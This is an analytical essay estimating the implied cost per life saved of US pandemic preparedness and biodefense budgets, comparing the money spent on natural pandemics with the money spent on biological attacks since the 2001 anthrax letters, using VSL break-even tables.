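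Masks are a better candidate because they are cheap and prevent infection. In their chapter on vaccines, Glennerster and colleagues cite a trial in Bangladesh in which giving villagers free surgical masks reduced confirmed symptomatic infections by more than 11 percent, even though many did not wear them. A stockpile of masks could similarly reduce infections in the months before a vaccine is ready, and could keep more nurses and doctors at work. No one has a good estimate of how many deaths a stockpile would prevent.

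Replacing expired supplies could soon take up nearly all of the American stockpile's budget. This cost is high because pandemics are rare. In Madhav and colleagues' model, an influenza pandemic occurs about once every 30 years, so a product that lasts five years has to be bought six times for each time it is needed. Rotating masks through hospitals before they expire would avoid much of this cost, but there is no comparable everyday demand for smallpox vaccine.

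### What earlier warning is worth

In Barnsley and colleagues' results, vaccinating 232 days earlier saves 8.3 million people, or about 36,000 for each day. At that rate, finding the virus a week earlier through biosurveillance would have saved roughly 250,000 people, just under 2 percent of the excess deaths, if scientists had then started on the vaccine a week earlier too. The first human infections probably occurred about six weeks before Chinese officials reported the outbreak, so finding them at once would have prevented perhaps 10 percent of the excess deaths.

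Early restrictions can also save lives without a vaccine. Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated that starting the same restrictions one week earlier would have prevented about half of the deaths reported in the United States by early May 2020, though some of those people would have caught the disease later. Governments knew about the virus in January and most waited until March, so the surveillance system did not cause the delay.

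The greatest benefit would come from stopping an outbreak altogether. Health workers contained SARS in 2003 after fewer than 800 deaths, but people with SARS are most infectious when visibly ill. COVID-19 spread before symptoms appeared, so containment would have been much harder even with perfect detection.

Detection networks are cheap compared with vaccine programs. CDC's wastewater monitoring cost about $125 million a year in 2025. In 2022, Siddhanth Sharma and colleagues proposed a more ambitious network, Threat Net. Hospitals covering about 30 percent of American emergency visits would sequence all the genetic material in samples from patients with severe respiratory illness. Sharma's team calculated that the network would cost $400 million to $800 million a year and would probably detect a virus like the one that causes COVID-19 after about 80 infections in the country.

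At the HHS value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.1 million, even the $800 million version would pay for itself by saving 57 Americans a year, or 0.2 percent of the 30,000 expected deaths in the middle estimate for the United States. That is a small share, but the network would still fall short of it if nobody acted on its findings.

### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

COVID-19 tested preparedness as a whole. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. Both then had high death rates, and the American rate of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 was about 50 percent above the global rate.

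In 2020 Najmul Haider and colleagues found that neither this index nor WHO's own evaluations were correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. Early comparisons like this one used reported deaths, which are lowest where governments test least, and did not fully allow for the older populations of rich countries. But a larger study in *The Lancet* in 2022 adjusted for age and other differences among 177 countries and also found no clear benefit from high scores. Countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections.

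Jorge Ledesma and colleagues re-examined the index in 2023. They used excess deaths instead of reported deaths and compared each country's total with the number expected from its age structure. By this measure, countries with higher scores did have lower mortality. Several members of the team had helped produce the index. But their measure of deaths is better than the one in the early studies, where underreporting was serious enough to have hidden a real effect.

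Even so, we can't use this correlation to calculate the share of deaths that preparedness prevents. Countries that score well also tend to be richer and better governed, and the index measures capacities, many of them on paper, not annual spending. But the American result makes a very high share hard to believe. If preparations had prevented half of the pandemic deaths in the United States, the country should not have ended up so far above the world average, even with an older and less healthy population.

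### A range for existing budgets

Vasco Grilo informally estimates that pandemic preparedness gains 0.00236 healthy life-years per dollar, or about $424 per healthy year. Any such estimate combines an expected toll, the fraction of it that a program prevents and the program's cost, so it is no more reliable than the guess at that fraction. Applying the estimate to a whole budget also assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first.

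On that assumption, Grilo's estimate cannot be right for American spending. At 25 to 30 healthy years lost per death, the $3.2 billion in the four federal budget lines would save 250,000 to 300,000 people a year, but the highest estimate of expected American deaths is 71,000. The estimate might still be right for the cheapest measures in a global program, where many more people are at risk.

For existing national budgets, the following shares seem defensible. They are judgments informed by the evidence above, not the output of a model.

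| | Share averted | When it would be about right |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | Antivirals do little, the next virus is not one that governments prepared for, and past spending speeds up vaccines only slightly |
| Middle | 5% | The money does about as much as having a vaccine in 200 days instead of 365 |
| High | 20% | The money brings a working vaccine forward by almost three months in a pandemic like COVID-19 |

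The middle value is slightly below the 6 percent for Glennerster and colleagues' program. Existing budgets buy much less factory capacity than that program would, but they also pay for research, stockpiles and surveillance. The high value requires vaccines that work well against the virus and a government that uses them quickly. Preparedness could prevent no deaths in a particular pandemic, but zero is too pessimistic as an average across pandemics, because research paid for in advance helped produce the COVID-19 vaccines.

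Madhav and colleagues estimate the deaths that remain after vaccination and distancing, so their figure excludes deaths that existing preparations already prevent. If those preparations prevent 20 percent of the deaths that would otherwise occur, 80 percent remain, and the lives saved equal 25 percent of the remaining deaths. If they prevent 5 percent, the lives saved equal about 5.3 percent of the remaining deaths, so the correction is negligible.

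The evidence is too coarse to justify assuming that preparedness can prevent a different share of deaths in 2026 than in 2019. BARDA's larger budget and the world's experience with making vaccines quickly suggest the share is higher now, but the cancelled mRNA projects suggest it is lower.

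## The implied cost per life before and after COVID-19

The US government spent about $91,000 per expected pandemic death in 2019 and about $104,000 in 2026, adjusted for inflation. If preparedness prevents 5 percent of those deaths, each life saved cost $1.8 million in 2019 and $2.1 million in 2026. Both figures are less than a sixth of the $14.1 million at which HHS values preventing a death. The increase is small compared with the uncertainty about how many deaths to expect and how many the spending prevents.

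### The calculation

The budget is the total of the four countermeasure lines, $2.73 billion in 2019 and $3.11 billion in 2026, both in 2025 prices. Expected American deaths are 10,000, 30,000 or 71,000 a year, and the share averted is 1, 5 or 20 percent. With the middle values, the sum for 2026 is:

$3.11 billion ÷ 30,000 = $104,000 per expected death

$104,000 ÷ 0.05 = $2.1 million per life saved

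The table repeats it for every combination. The last three columns give the cost per expected life saved.

| Expected US deaths per year | Budget year | Spending per expected death | 1% averted | 5% averted | 20% averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2019 | $273,000 | $27.3 million | $5.5 million | $1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 2026 | $311,000 | $31.1 million | $6.2 million | $1.6 million |
| 30,000 | 2019 | $91,000 | $9.1 million | $1.8 million | $0.46 million |
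| 30,000 | 2026 | $104,000 | $10.4 million | $2.1 million | $0.52 million |
| 71,000 | 2019 | $38,000 | $3.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.19 million |
| 71,000 | 2026 | $44,000 | $4.4 million | $0.9 million | $0.22 million |

Anyone who prefers other inputs can scale these results by the same factor. Small differences in the budget figures hardly change the results. For example, HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund Operating Plan for 2019* (2019) lists $603.9 million for the stockpile instead of $610 million. Using that figure would lower the 2019 prices by 0.3 percent.

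The cost per life exceeds $14.1 million, the value the government's own health department places on a life, only when the lowest death toll is combined with the lowest share of deaths averted.

ASPR puts all of HHS's countermeasure work at $6.7 billion for 2025. That is $670,000 per expected death at the low toll, $223,000 at the middle toll and $94,000 at the high toll. A cruder range of tolls gives similar prices. Its low end is about 16,500 American deaths a year, which the mortality loss in Glennerster and colleagues would imply without the correction for later growth in the VSL. Its high end is roughly 100,000, the US population share of the highest world estimate. Over that range, $6.7 billion is about $65,000 to $400,000 per expected death.

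### How little the budget has to achieve

The share averted is the weakest input. At $14.1 million per life, the break-even shares are:

| Expected US deaths per year | Four lines, 2026 ($3.1 billion) | All HHS countermeasures, 2025 ($6.7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 30,000 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 71,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

With 30,000 expected deaths, the four lines are worth their cost if they save about 220 Americans a year. That is about 0.7 percent of the deaths, less than even the pessimistic estimate of 1 percent. The case is weaker for the $6.7 billion budget. If only 10,000 deaths are expected, it has to prevent 4.8 percent of them, almost exactly the middle estimate of what preparedness achieves. Someone who accepts the lower toll and counts every program could reasonably doubt that the lives saved alone justify the budget.

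The break-even point also depends on the VSL. With a VSL rounded to $10 million and the cruder toll of 16,500 deaths, spending $6.7 billion breaks even if it averts about 4 percent of those deaths. With the corrected toll of 10,000, it must avert 6.7 percent.

The regional figures of Fan and colleagues imply 7,500 American deaths, and even at that number the four lines have to avert only 2.9 percent of them. Fan and colleagues also estimate that pandemic influenza costs high-income countries a little over 0.3 percent of national income a year, counting both deaths and lost income. The four lines cost about 0.01 percent of GDP, or about a thirtieth of the expected loss, so on that estimate they have to prevent around 3 percent of it to break even.

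### Whether COVID-19 changed the price

Every 2026 price in the first table is 14 percent above the 2019 price because both years use the same expected deaths and shares averted. Nearly all of this increase matches growth in national income. HHS's VSL also rises with national income, so the price barely changed relative to the government's value for a life.

Expected deaths may also have changed, so the next table holds the 2026 budget fixed and varies them, starting from 30,000 in 2019. The two growth rates come from Madhav and colleagues' sensitivity test.

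| Expected deaths since 2019 | Spending per expected death, 2026 | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $104,000 | +14% |
| Up by a seventh | $91,000 | none |
| Up 5 percent a year | $74,000 | −19% |
| Down 2 percent a year | $119,000 | +31% |

The second row shows the result of counting COVID-19 as one more epidemic year in Glennerster and colleagues' method. The death toll and the budget both rise by a seventh, so the implied cost per life doesn't change.

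COVID-19 probably changed what people knew about the risk more than it changed the risk itself. If pandemics are more dangerous than people thought in 2019, the higher toll applies to 2019 as well, and the price still rises by 14 percent. But lawmakers could act only on what they believed at the time. Suppose they expected 10,000 deaths a year in 2019 and expect 30,000 now. The implied price per expected death would then have fallen from $273,000 to $104,000, or by more than 60 percent. The size of this fall is a guess, because no one recorded what lawmakers expected. Its direction is more certain, since the price fell as long as the pandemic raised their estimate of annual deaths by more than a seventh.

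The cost per life also depends on the share of deaths averted. If BARDA's larger budget raised that share from 5 to 5.7 percent, the cost per life would be the same as in 2019. If cancelling the mRNA projects lowered the share to 4 percent, the cost would be $2.6 million, over 40 percent more than in 2019.

The increase is smaller after including CDC's state grants and hospital preparedness, for which ASPR has $307 million in 2026. For research, the best comparison is between 2018 and 2025. HHS's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget Fiscal Years 2017-2021* lists $4.45 billion for 2018, excluding CDC, and the matching total for 2025 is $6.24 billion. Prices rose about 28 percent between those years.

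| What is counted, in 2025 prices | Before | After | Real change | Spending per expected death, at 30,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four lines, 2019 and 2026 | $2.7 billion | $3.1 billion | +14% | $91,000, then $104,000 |
| The same, with state and hospital preparedness | $3.9 billion | $4.1 billion | +5% | $130,000, then $137,000 |
| HHS countermeasures without CDC, 2018 and 2025 | $5.7 billion | $6.2 billion | +9% | $190,000, then $208,000 |

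The third row is the least reliable because what counts as a countermeasure may differ between the two multiyear budgets. NIH, the largest research funder counted here, got almost no real increase in funding.

All three counts rose by less than a sixth after a pandemic that killed about a million Americans. The president's request for 2027 would more than reverse the increase. It would cut CDC's state grants by more than half, to $350 million, and end the separate hospital grants. Spending on the four lines plus state and hospital preparedness would fall to about $100,000 per expected death, more than a fifth below the 2019 level.

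### Which inputs matter most

The table below starts from the middle case for 2026 and changes one input at a time. Where a row shows two changes, the results are listed in the same order.

| Input | Change | Cost per life saved | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | none | $2.1 million | 0.7% |
| Share averted | 1% or 20% | $10.4 million or $0.5 million | 0.7% |
| Expected deaths | 10,000 or 71,000 | $6.2 million or $0.9 million | 2.2% or 0.3% |
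| Programs counted | half of the four lines, or $9 billion | $1.0 million or $6.0 million | 0.4% or 2.1% |
| Avoided economic losses | subtracted from the cost | $1.0 million | 0.7% |
| Economic cost of taxation | adds 30% to the budget | $2.7 million | 1.0% |
| VSL | $6.6 million or $21.5 million | $2.1 million | 1.6% or 0.5% |

Varying the share of deaths averted changes the cost per life by a factor of 20, more than varying any other input, but doesn't affect the break-even share. Varying the death toll changes both by a factor of seven.

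The choice of programs affects the implied cost per life almost as much as the death toll does. Someone who thinks half of the four lines guards mainly against attacks and accidents could fairly count only the other half. The $9 billion count adds CDC's work on detecting outbreaks to the $7.7 billion for countermeasures and state and hospital preparedness. CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* lists $231 million in 2025 for influenza planning, $214 million for emerging infections, $293 million for protecting health abroad and $298 million for surveillance and informatics. Quarantine, genetic sequencing, laboratory support and better data systems bring CDC's total to about $1.3 billion. Some of that may already be in the $6.7 billion, and much of the surveillance money tracks other diseases, so $9 billion is probably too high.

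Excluding threats that cannot spread between people lowers the implied cost per life under the wider budget only from $4.5 million to $3.5 million. In its plan for 2017 to 2021, HHS assigned $5.4 billion of $24.8 billion, or 22 percent, to anthrax, botulism, chemical weapons and radiation. Removing the same share from the $6.7 billion budget leaves $5.2 billion. The percentage is only a rough guide because the plan's last two years were estimates of need.

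Influenza gets the least money relative to its expected deaths. Based on Madhav and colleagues' simulations, it accounts for about 19,000 of the 30,000 deaths, but its own budget line makes up only a tenth of the four lines' total. That line amounted to about $17,000 per expected influenza death in 2019 and about $16,000 in 2026. Other budgets also pay for antivirals in the stockpile and influenza research at NIH.

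Crediting avoided economic losses against the spending halves the cost per life. Glennerster and colleagues put lost output and lost schooling at $193 billion a year worldwide, or 27 percent of all expected losses. Lost output alone is 16 percent of their total, the same share that Fan and colleagues attribute to lost income. Without later income growth, the $193 billion falls to about $116 billion in the first year. The US part of that, based on the country's share of world GDP, is about $33 billion in 2025 prices.

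If the four lines avert 5 percent of that $33 billion, they save the economy $1.65 billion a year, over half of what they cost. The remaining $1.46 billion saves 1,500 lives at just under $1 million each. Counting the economic losses hardly changes the break-even share, because preventing 30,000 deaths is worth $423 billion at HHS's value, 13 times those losses.

American spending also saves people in other countries, whom the table doesn't count. If it averted 0.1 percent of the 720,000 annual deaths that Fan and colleagues expect worldwide, it would save 720 people a year. Even if some of those 720 were already in the American count, the cost per life would fall to around $1.4 million.

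Taxation has the opposite effect, because raising a dollar in taxes discourages some work and investment. Glennerster and colleagues test an extra cost of up to 30 cents per dollar, and even 30 cents makes less difference than most of the other changes.

Several unfavorable assumptions together can reverse the conclusion. If spending is $9 billion, expected deaths are 10,000 and 1 percent of them are averted, the cost per life saved is $90 million. With half the spending on the four lines, 71,000 expected deaths and 20 percent averted, it is about $110,000. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap between them is a good reason to quote the $2.1 million figure only with its assumptions.

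### Cheap lives or a low price

A low average price per life may mean that lives were cheap to save and the government bought all the protection worth having. It may also mean that the government stopped buying early and left other lives unsaved that would have been cheap to save. The way to tell is to look at the price per life of the next measure the government could have bought. If that price is also low, the government stopped early.

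Judging by models, very cheap measures were still available. In Glennerster and colleagues' global vaccine program, lowering the VSL from $1.3 million to $1 million reduces the net gain from $504 billion to $399 billion. Each $1 million of VSL therefore adds $350 billion to the net gain, so the program saves the equivalent of 350,000 lives after discounting and income growth. Its additional cost is $35 billion, or $100,000 per life. Even with a VSL of zero, the program would have a net gain of $49 billion, because its economic savings exceed its cost.

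An American version of the global program would cost about $0.4 billion a year in 2025 prices, with the initial investment spread over time at 4 percent interest. If it averted 6 percent of 30,000 deaths a year, the same share that the global program averts in the model, each life saved would cost around $200,000. Economists proposed the program and Congress never voted on it, so this estimate shows only what the government could have bought.

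Congress also did not vote on ASPR's estimate of need. The requests that presidents sent to Congress are better evidence. The third column shows the additional share of deaths each sum would have to avert to cost less than $14.1 million per life saved, assuming 30,000 expected deaths.

| Offer | Yearly cost, 2025 prices | Additional share needed | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping ASPR funds that the president wanted to cut in 2026 | $0.8 billion | 0.2% | Accepted |
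| Biden's two later requests, each $20 billion over five years | $4.2 billion | 1.0% | Refused |
| Biden's first request, $88.2 billion over five years | $19.4 billion | 4.6% | Refused |

The first Biden request is weak evidence of a low price. If it had averted another 5 percent of deaths, each life saved would have cost about $13 million, close to the HHS value. A lawmaker could reasonably have considered that too expensive.

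The smaller requests are harder to dismiss. Each was for more than ten times the yearly cost of the American vaccine program, and would be worth the money if it averted just 1 percent of deaths. Even with 10,000 expected deaths, the threshold is 3 percent, half the share that the vaccine program averts in the model. A program spending $4.2 billion a year would avert less than 3 percent only if it were very poorly managed.

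If the money Congress refused would have averted 6 percent of deaths, it would have saved lives at about $2.3 million each. The budget Congress approved costs about $2.1 million per life at the middle share. The two numbers are close by coincidence, because both depend on rough guesses about the share averted. But the second explanation fits the refusals better, because Congress stopped paying while saving a life still cost much less than the official VSL. This assumes that lawmakers expected the requests to save lives on that scale, and they may have refused for other reasons.

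Uncertainty about the death toll affects both prices per life by about the same proportion. With 71,000 expected deaths, Congress accepted a price of $0.9 million per life and refused one of $1.0 million. With 10,000, it accepted $6.2 million and refused $7 million, which is still only half the value HHS uses for a life.

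## Biodefense spending since 2001 and its implied value per life

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of federal research. Congress then raised HHS's bioterrorism budget almost tenfold in one year. By most estimates of the risk, the federal government has since spent more per expected death on biological attacks than on natural pandemics, often many times more. It has spent less only if engineered pandemics have a substantial chance of wiping out humanity.

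### The surge after the letters

Biodefense, or protection against disease used as a weapon, was already growing before the 2001 attacks. Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, wrote that HHS had become part of the national-security apparatus for the first time (Clarke, *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism*, 1999). In September 2000 the government signed a $343 million contract for smallpox vaccine, according to BioWorld. But yearly budgets were modest. HHS had $297 million for bioterrorism in 2001, and President Bush at first proposed $350 million for 2002.

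On January 10, 2002, President Bush signed a law that provided $2.9 billion in bioterror funding. HHS's *Bioterror Funding Provides Blueprint to Build a Strong New Public Health Infrastructure* (2002) lists $940 million for state and local public health, $645 million for the drug stockpile and $512 million for smallpox vaccine. The stockpile had received only $50 million a year since 1999, according to Government Executive's *Efforts to prevent bioterror attacks intensify* (2002). Bush's proposed 2003 budget included $1.75 billion for bioterrorism work at NIH, up from $274 million, according to CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending*.

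Smallpox no longer exists in nature, but officials feared that a hostile state or group might have kept the virus. HHS's *Acambis/Baxter will produce 155 million doses by end of 2002* (2001) announced a $428 million contract that would bring the stockpile to 286 million doses, enough for every American. The new doses cost $2.76 each. At a VSL of $10 million, the contract had to save 43 lives over the years that the vaccine stayed usable to break even. If the vaccine would save 10,000 people in an outbreak, a 0.4 percent chance of an outbreak during those years would justify the cost.

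Project BioShield followed in 2004. Congress set aside $5.6 billion in advance to cover ten years of purchases. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, list what the fund had paid for by 2013:

| Use of the BioShield fund | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Anthrax vaccine | 699 |
| Anthrax treatments | 494 |
| Smallpox vaccine and drugs | 975 |
| Botulism antitoxin | 476 |
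| Products against radiation | 39 |
| Transfers to BARDA | 1,612 |
| Transfers to NIH and to pandemic influenza | 441 |

In 2006, HHS cancelled the fund's largest contract, $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine, after the company missed a deadline. HHS recovered all but $2 million.

The stockpile bought anthrax vaccine from its own budget too. A September 2008 contract, with deliveries over several years, was worth $405 million, when the stockpile's entire annual budget was $552 million. In 2021 the New York Times reported that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half of the stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade. The vaccine would be useless in a pandemic, and buying it left less money for masks.

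BioWatch, which the Department of Homeland Security started in 2003, samples the air in more than 30 cities for dangerous germs. Sell and Watson put its cost at $85 million in 2007 and $115 million in 2013. According to *Biosurveillance*, a review of detection systems, most people agree that the cost is justified if the probability of an attack remains high. At $100 million a year, BioWatch has to save an expected ten lives a year to be worth its cost at $10 million per life. If an early alarm would save 10,000 people after a large release, the yearly chance of such a release in a covered city has to be at least 1 in 1,000. The sensors also have to detect the release in time, and their record is poor. By 2014 they had raised more than a hundred alarms, none because of an attack.

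### What the yearly counts include

No official total exists for biodefense spending, because neither Congress nor the White House budget office tracks the programs as a whole. Sell and Watson's research center added up the agencies' budgets each year, but Sell and Watson combine 2001 to 2005 into one sum. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives single-year figures in *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) and *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008), which include more military spending than Sell and Watson do.

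| Fiscal year | Center for Arms Control, billions | Sell and Watson, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.3 | |
| 2002 | $5.0 | |
| 2003 | $5.6 | |
| 2004 | $7.2 | |
| 2005 | $9.5 | |
| 2001–05 together | $28.6 | $24.4 |
| 2006 | $6.7 | $5.8 |
| 2007 | $6.2 | $5.5 |
| 2008 | $6.5 | $5.5 |
| 2009 | $9.0 (request) | $8.2 |

The peaks in 2005 and 2009 come from BioShield installments, which the fund spent over several years. From 2010 to 2013, Sell and Watson's total stayed between $5.6 billion and $5.9 billion. CSBA's *Avoiding the Plague* uses a wider count and puts 2007 spending at about $8 billion, about 330 percent above the level before September 11 after adjusting for inflation.

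Most of this money had other purposes as well. Of the $78.8 billion that Sell and Watson count from 2001 through the 2014 budget request, only $13.9 billion was for programs that dealt solely with biological attacks. In 2025 prices, that is about $1.6 billion a year out of about $8.7 billion.

The researchers later counted all health security spending. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimate $12.9 billion for 2017, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) found $13.6 billion in the budget request for 2019. About 13 percent of the 2017 money was for bioterrorism, 10 percent was for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, and more than half was for general preparedness. In 2017, the government spent about $2.2 billion in 2025 prices specifically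 on attacks and $1.7 billion on natural outbreaks.

### Estimating deaths from attacks

Deliberate attacks have killed so few people that estimates of their expected toll depend almost entirely on judgment. The Department of Homeland Security made its first full estimate in 2006, covering 28 biological agents. Its analysts broke an attack into steps, such as choosing an agent, obtaining it and releasing it, and experts gave a probability for each step. The analysts multiplied these probabilities to get the chance of each kind of attack, then multiplied that chance by the likely deaths to get an expected toll.

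In 2008 a National Academies committee advised the government not to base decisions on this method until the department had corrected it. The committee's main criticism was that the method treated terrorists' choices as random, although attackers can respond to defenses. Suppose two weapons each have a 0.5 percent yearly chance of use and would each kill 10,000 people, which makes 100 expected deaths a year. A drug that halves the deaths from one weapon cuts the total to 75 if attackers don't react. If they all switch to the other weapon, the total stays at 100. The department keeps its detailed results secret, so outsiders can't use them to calculate a price per life.

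Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, start from the historical record instead. They assume one small attack a year, a 10 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 to 1,000 people, and a 1 percent chance of one that kills 10,000 to 100,000. Together, these give about 110 to 1,110 expected deaths a year worldwide. The assumptions rest on little data, since historians list only 18 known or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, many of them in the world wars.

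History can't say much about engineered pandemics, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the yearly risk of human extinction in three ways:

- At a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. The figure for natural pandemics was 0.05 percent.
- Research on enhanced viruses, through accident or misuse, has a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance of starting a pandemic each year. They assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction, a number they call somewhat arbitrary.
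- Past terrorist attacks follow a power law in which an attack ten times deadlier is about a third as likely. Extending it to attacks that kill over 5 billion people, and assuming that a tenth of those lead to extinction, gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million. The same method applied to wars gives 0.5 in a million.

With one attack a year and a limit of 8 billion deaths, the power law also implies an average of about 179,000 deaths a year worldwide (the area under its exceedance curve), over 99 percent of them from attacks that kill more than a million people. This assumes that every attack kills someone, but of the 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, spread over about 40 years, only two did. With one deadly attack every 20 years, the average drops to about 9,000 deaths a year, almost all of them still from attacks far larger than any in the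 data.

Later estimates vary just as widely. In 2015, Crystal Boddie and colleagues reported in *Science* that experts put the chance of a large biological attack within ten years at 57.5 percent on average, with individual answers ranging from 1 to 100 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) gave a 0.8 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median specialist gave 3 percent. None of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates accounts for help that attackers might get from AI.

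### The attack risk that would justify the spending

At a VSL of $10 million, each $1 billion a year breaks even if it saves 100 expected lives a year. With HHS's $14.1 million, 71 lives are enough. The yearly chance of an attack that this requires is:

Required probability = 100 ÷ (deaths in the attack × share averted)

| Deaths without the program | Required yearly chance if it averts 50% | Required yearly chance if it averts 10% |
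|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Published scenarios for a large anthrax release over a city range from tens of thousands of deaths to more than a million. If an attack would kill 100,000 people and the program would prevent half of those deaths, the spending breaks even at a 1 in 500 annual chance of attack. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 percent annual chance is for the whole world. If a fifth of those attacks hit the United States, the US chance is 1 in 500, which is just enough if each attack would kill 100,000 people. If each would kill 10,000, the chance would have to be 1 in 50, ten times higher.

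Justifying the full $8.7 billion a year would require a 1.7 percent annual chance of the same attack, which is more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie give for the entire world. The experts in the *Science* survey gave a much higher estimate of 57.5 percent over ten years, or about 8 percent a year, but a large attack can kill far fewer than 100,000 people. Alarming forecasts also have a poor record. In 2008 a federal commission said that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, but no mass-casualty biological attack followed. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* criticizes policymakers for treating such attacks as imminent with little analysis of who would carry them out.

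The next table shows the estimates converted into American deaths. The figures for the historical attacks are based on the generous assumption that all of them strike the United States. The rest are based on the assumption that Americans die at the same rate as everyone else.

| Source of the estimate | Expected US deaths per year | Share that $1 billion a year must avert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks like those on record | 110–1,110 | 9–90% |
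| Extinction, from virus research | 5–270 | at least 37% |
| Extinction, from the power law | 170–480 | 21–59% |
| A tenth of humanity killed, superforecasters | 3,500 | 2.9% |
| A tenth of humanity killed, specialists | 13,000 | 0.8% |
| Extinction, 2008 survey | 74,000 | 0.1% |

Preventing a fifth of the deaths from an anthrax attack is plausible, because antibiotics work if people get them early, but preventing a fifth of extinction risk is not plausible. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that stronger health systems would reduce that risk by only 1 percent, since anyone trying to kill everybody would design the disease to defeat medical defenses. At 1 percent, only the 2008 survey and, narrowly, the specialists' estimate justify the $1 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the survey's answers as probably highly subjective and unreliable.

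### The price compared with natural pandemics

The 2017 budget gives the fairest comparison because the same researchers sorted both kinds of spending for the same year. The comparison excludes general preparedness spending from both sides.

| Threat | Spending, 2025 prices | Expected US deaths per year | Spending per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics, middle estimate | $1.7 billion | 30,000 | $56,000 |
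| Attacks like those on record | $2.2 billion | 1,110 at most | at least $2 million |
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters | $2.2 billion | 3,500 | $630,000 |
| Engineered pandemic, specialists | $2.2 billion | 13,000 | $170,000 |
| Extinction, 2008 survey | $2.2 billion | 74,000 | $30,000 |

Judged by past attacks, the government spent at least 35 times as much per expected death on deliberate threats as on natural ones. The gap in cost per life saved may be much smaller. If drugs and vaccines prevent half of the deaths from a conventional attack, each life saved costs $4 million or more, compared with $1.1 million for natural pandemics under the middle assumption that 5 percent of deaths are prevented. For engineered pandemics, the gap widens if only 1 percent of deaths are prevented. Each life saved then costs $63 million on the superforecasters' estimate and $17 million on the specialists'.

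Millett and Snyder-Beattie also calculate the price of saving a year of life, supposing that the world spends $250 billion over a century on bringing health systems up to international standards and that this prevents 20 percent of deaths from ordinary attacks. For attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, the price is $250,000 to $2.5 million. They assume 50 years per life, so each death prevented costs $12.5 million to $125 million, and even the lowest figure is close to HHS's value. These figures are too high in one respect, because the calculation attributes the whole cost to preventing deaths from attacks, although better health systems would also stop natural outbreaks.

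The cost of saving a year of life by preventing extinction depends on whether future generations count. If they count fully, it is between 12 cents and $1,600. Discounting future lives at 5 percent a year raises it to between $1,300 and $52,000 with the 2008 survey, $190,000 to $500,000 with the power law, and $330,000 to $16 million with the virus-research estimate. Of these discounted figures, only the survey-based ones meet the common health-care limit of $100,000 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use for comparison. The power-law figures also fall below HHS's own value for a year of life, $611,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation omits catastrophes between 100,000 deaths and extinction, such as an engineered pandemic that kills 50 million people, which may be more likely than extinction.

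### Why attacks get more money per expected death

Fear after a deliberate attack and the habits of national-security budgeting best explain the surge. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people want more protection from hazards they dread than from familiar ones that kill more people. Spending followed this pattern. HHS biodefense spending rose tenfold after anthrax killed five people, while funding for the four countermeasure lines rose 14 percent in real terms after COVID-19 killed about a million Americans. The anthrax letters did show that someone could and would use anthrax, and September 11 had just shown that terrorists wanted to kill thousands. But COVID-19 provided at least as much new information about pandemics.

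Defense planners also rarely work out a cost per expected death. They ask what an enemy could do and pay to be ready for it. Biodefense looked cheap by that standard, and CSBA points out that the government spent far more each year on conventional military forces. Congress funded BioShield ten years in advance, as it might a weapons program, but in 2022 it refused President Biden's request for five years of guaranteed pandemic funding.

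Deterrence could justify a higher price per life. Having a vaccine for every American makes smallpox a less useful weapon, and counts of lives saved by medicine leave out attacks that were deterred. But nobody can observe how many attacks the stockpile has deterred. The Justice Department concluded that a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove he did it. After 2001, the government paid for two national and nine regional high-containment laboratories. If the department was right about the letters, more biodefense research could also add to the risk by giving more people access to dangerous germs.

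Contractors probably influenced what the government bought more than how much it spent. Emergent BioSolutions supplied the anthrax vaccine and lobbied heavily for the purchases, which helps explain why that one product took so much of the stockpile's budget. But the big increase in spending came in January 2002, before BioShield existed, and the government gave its largest BioShield contract to one of Emergent's competitors.

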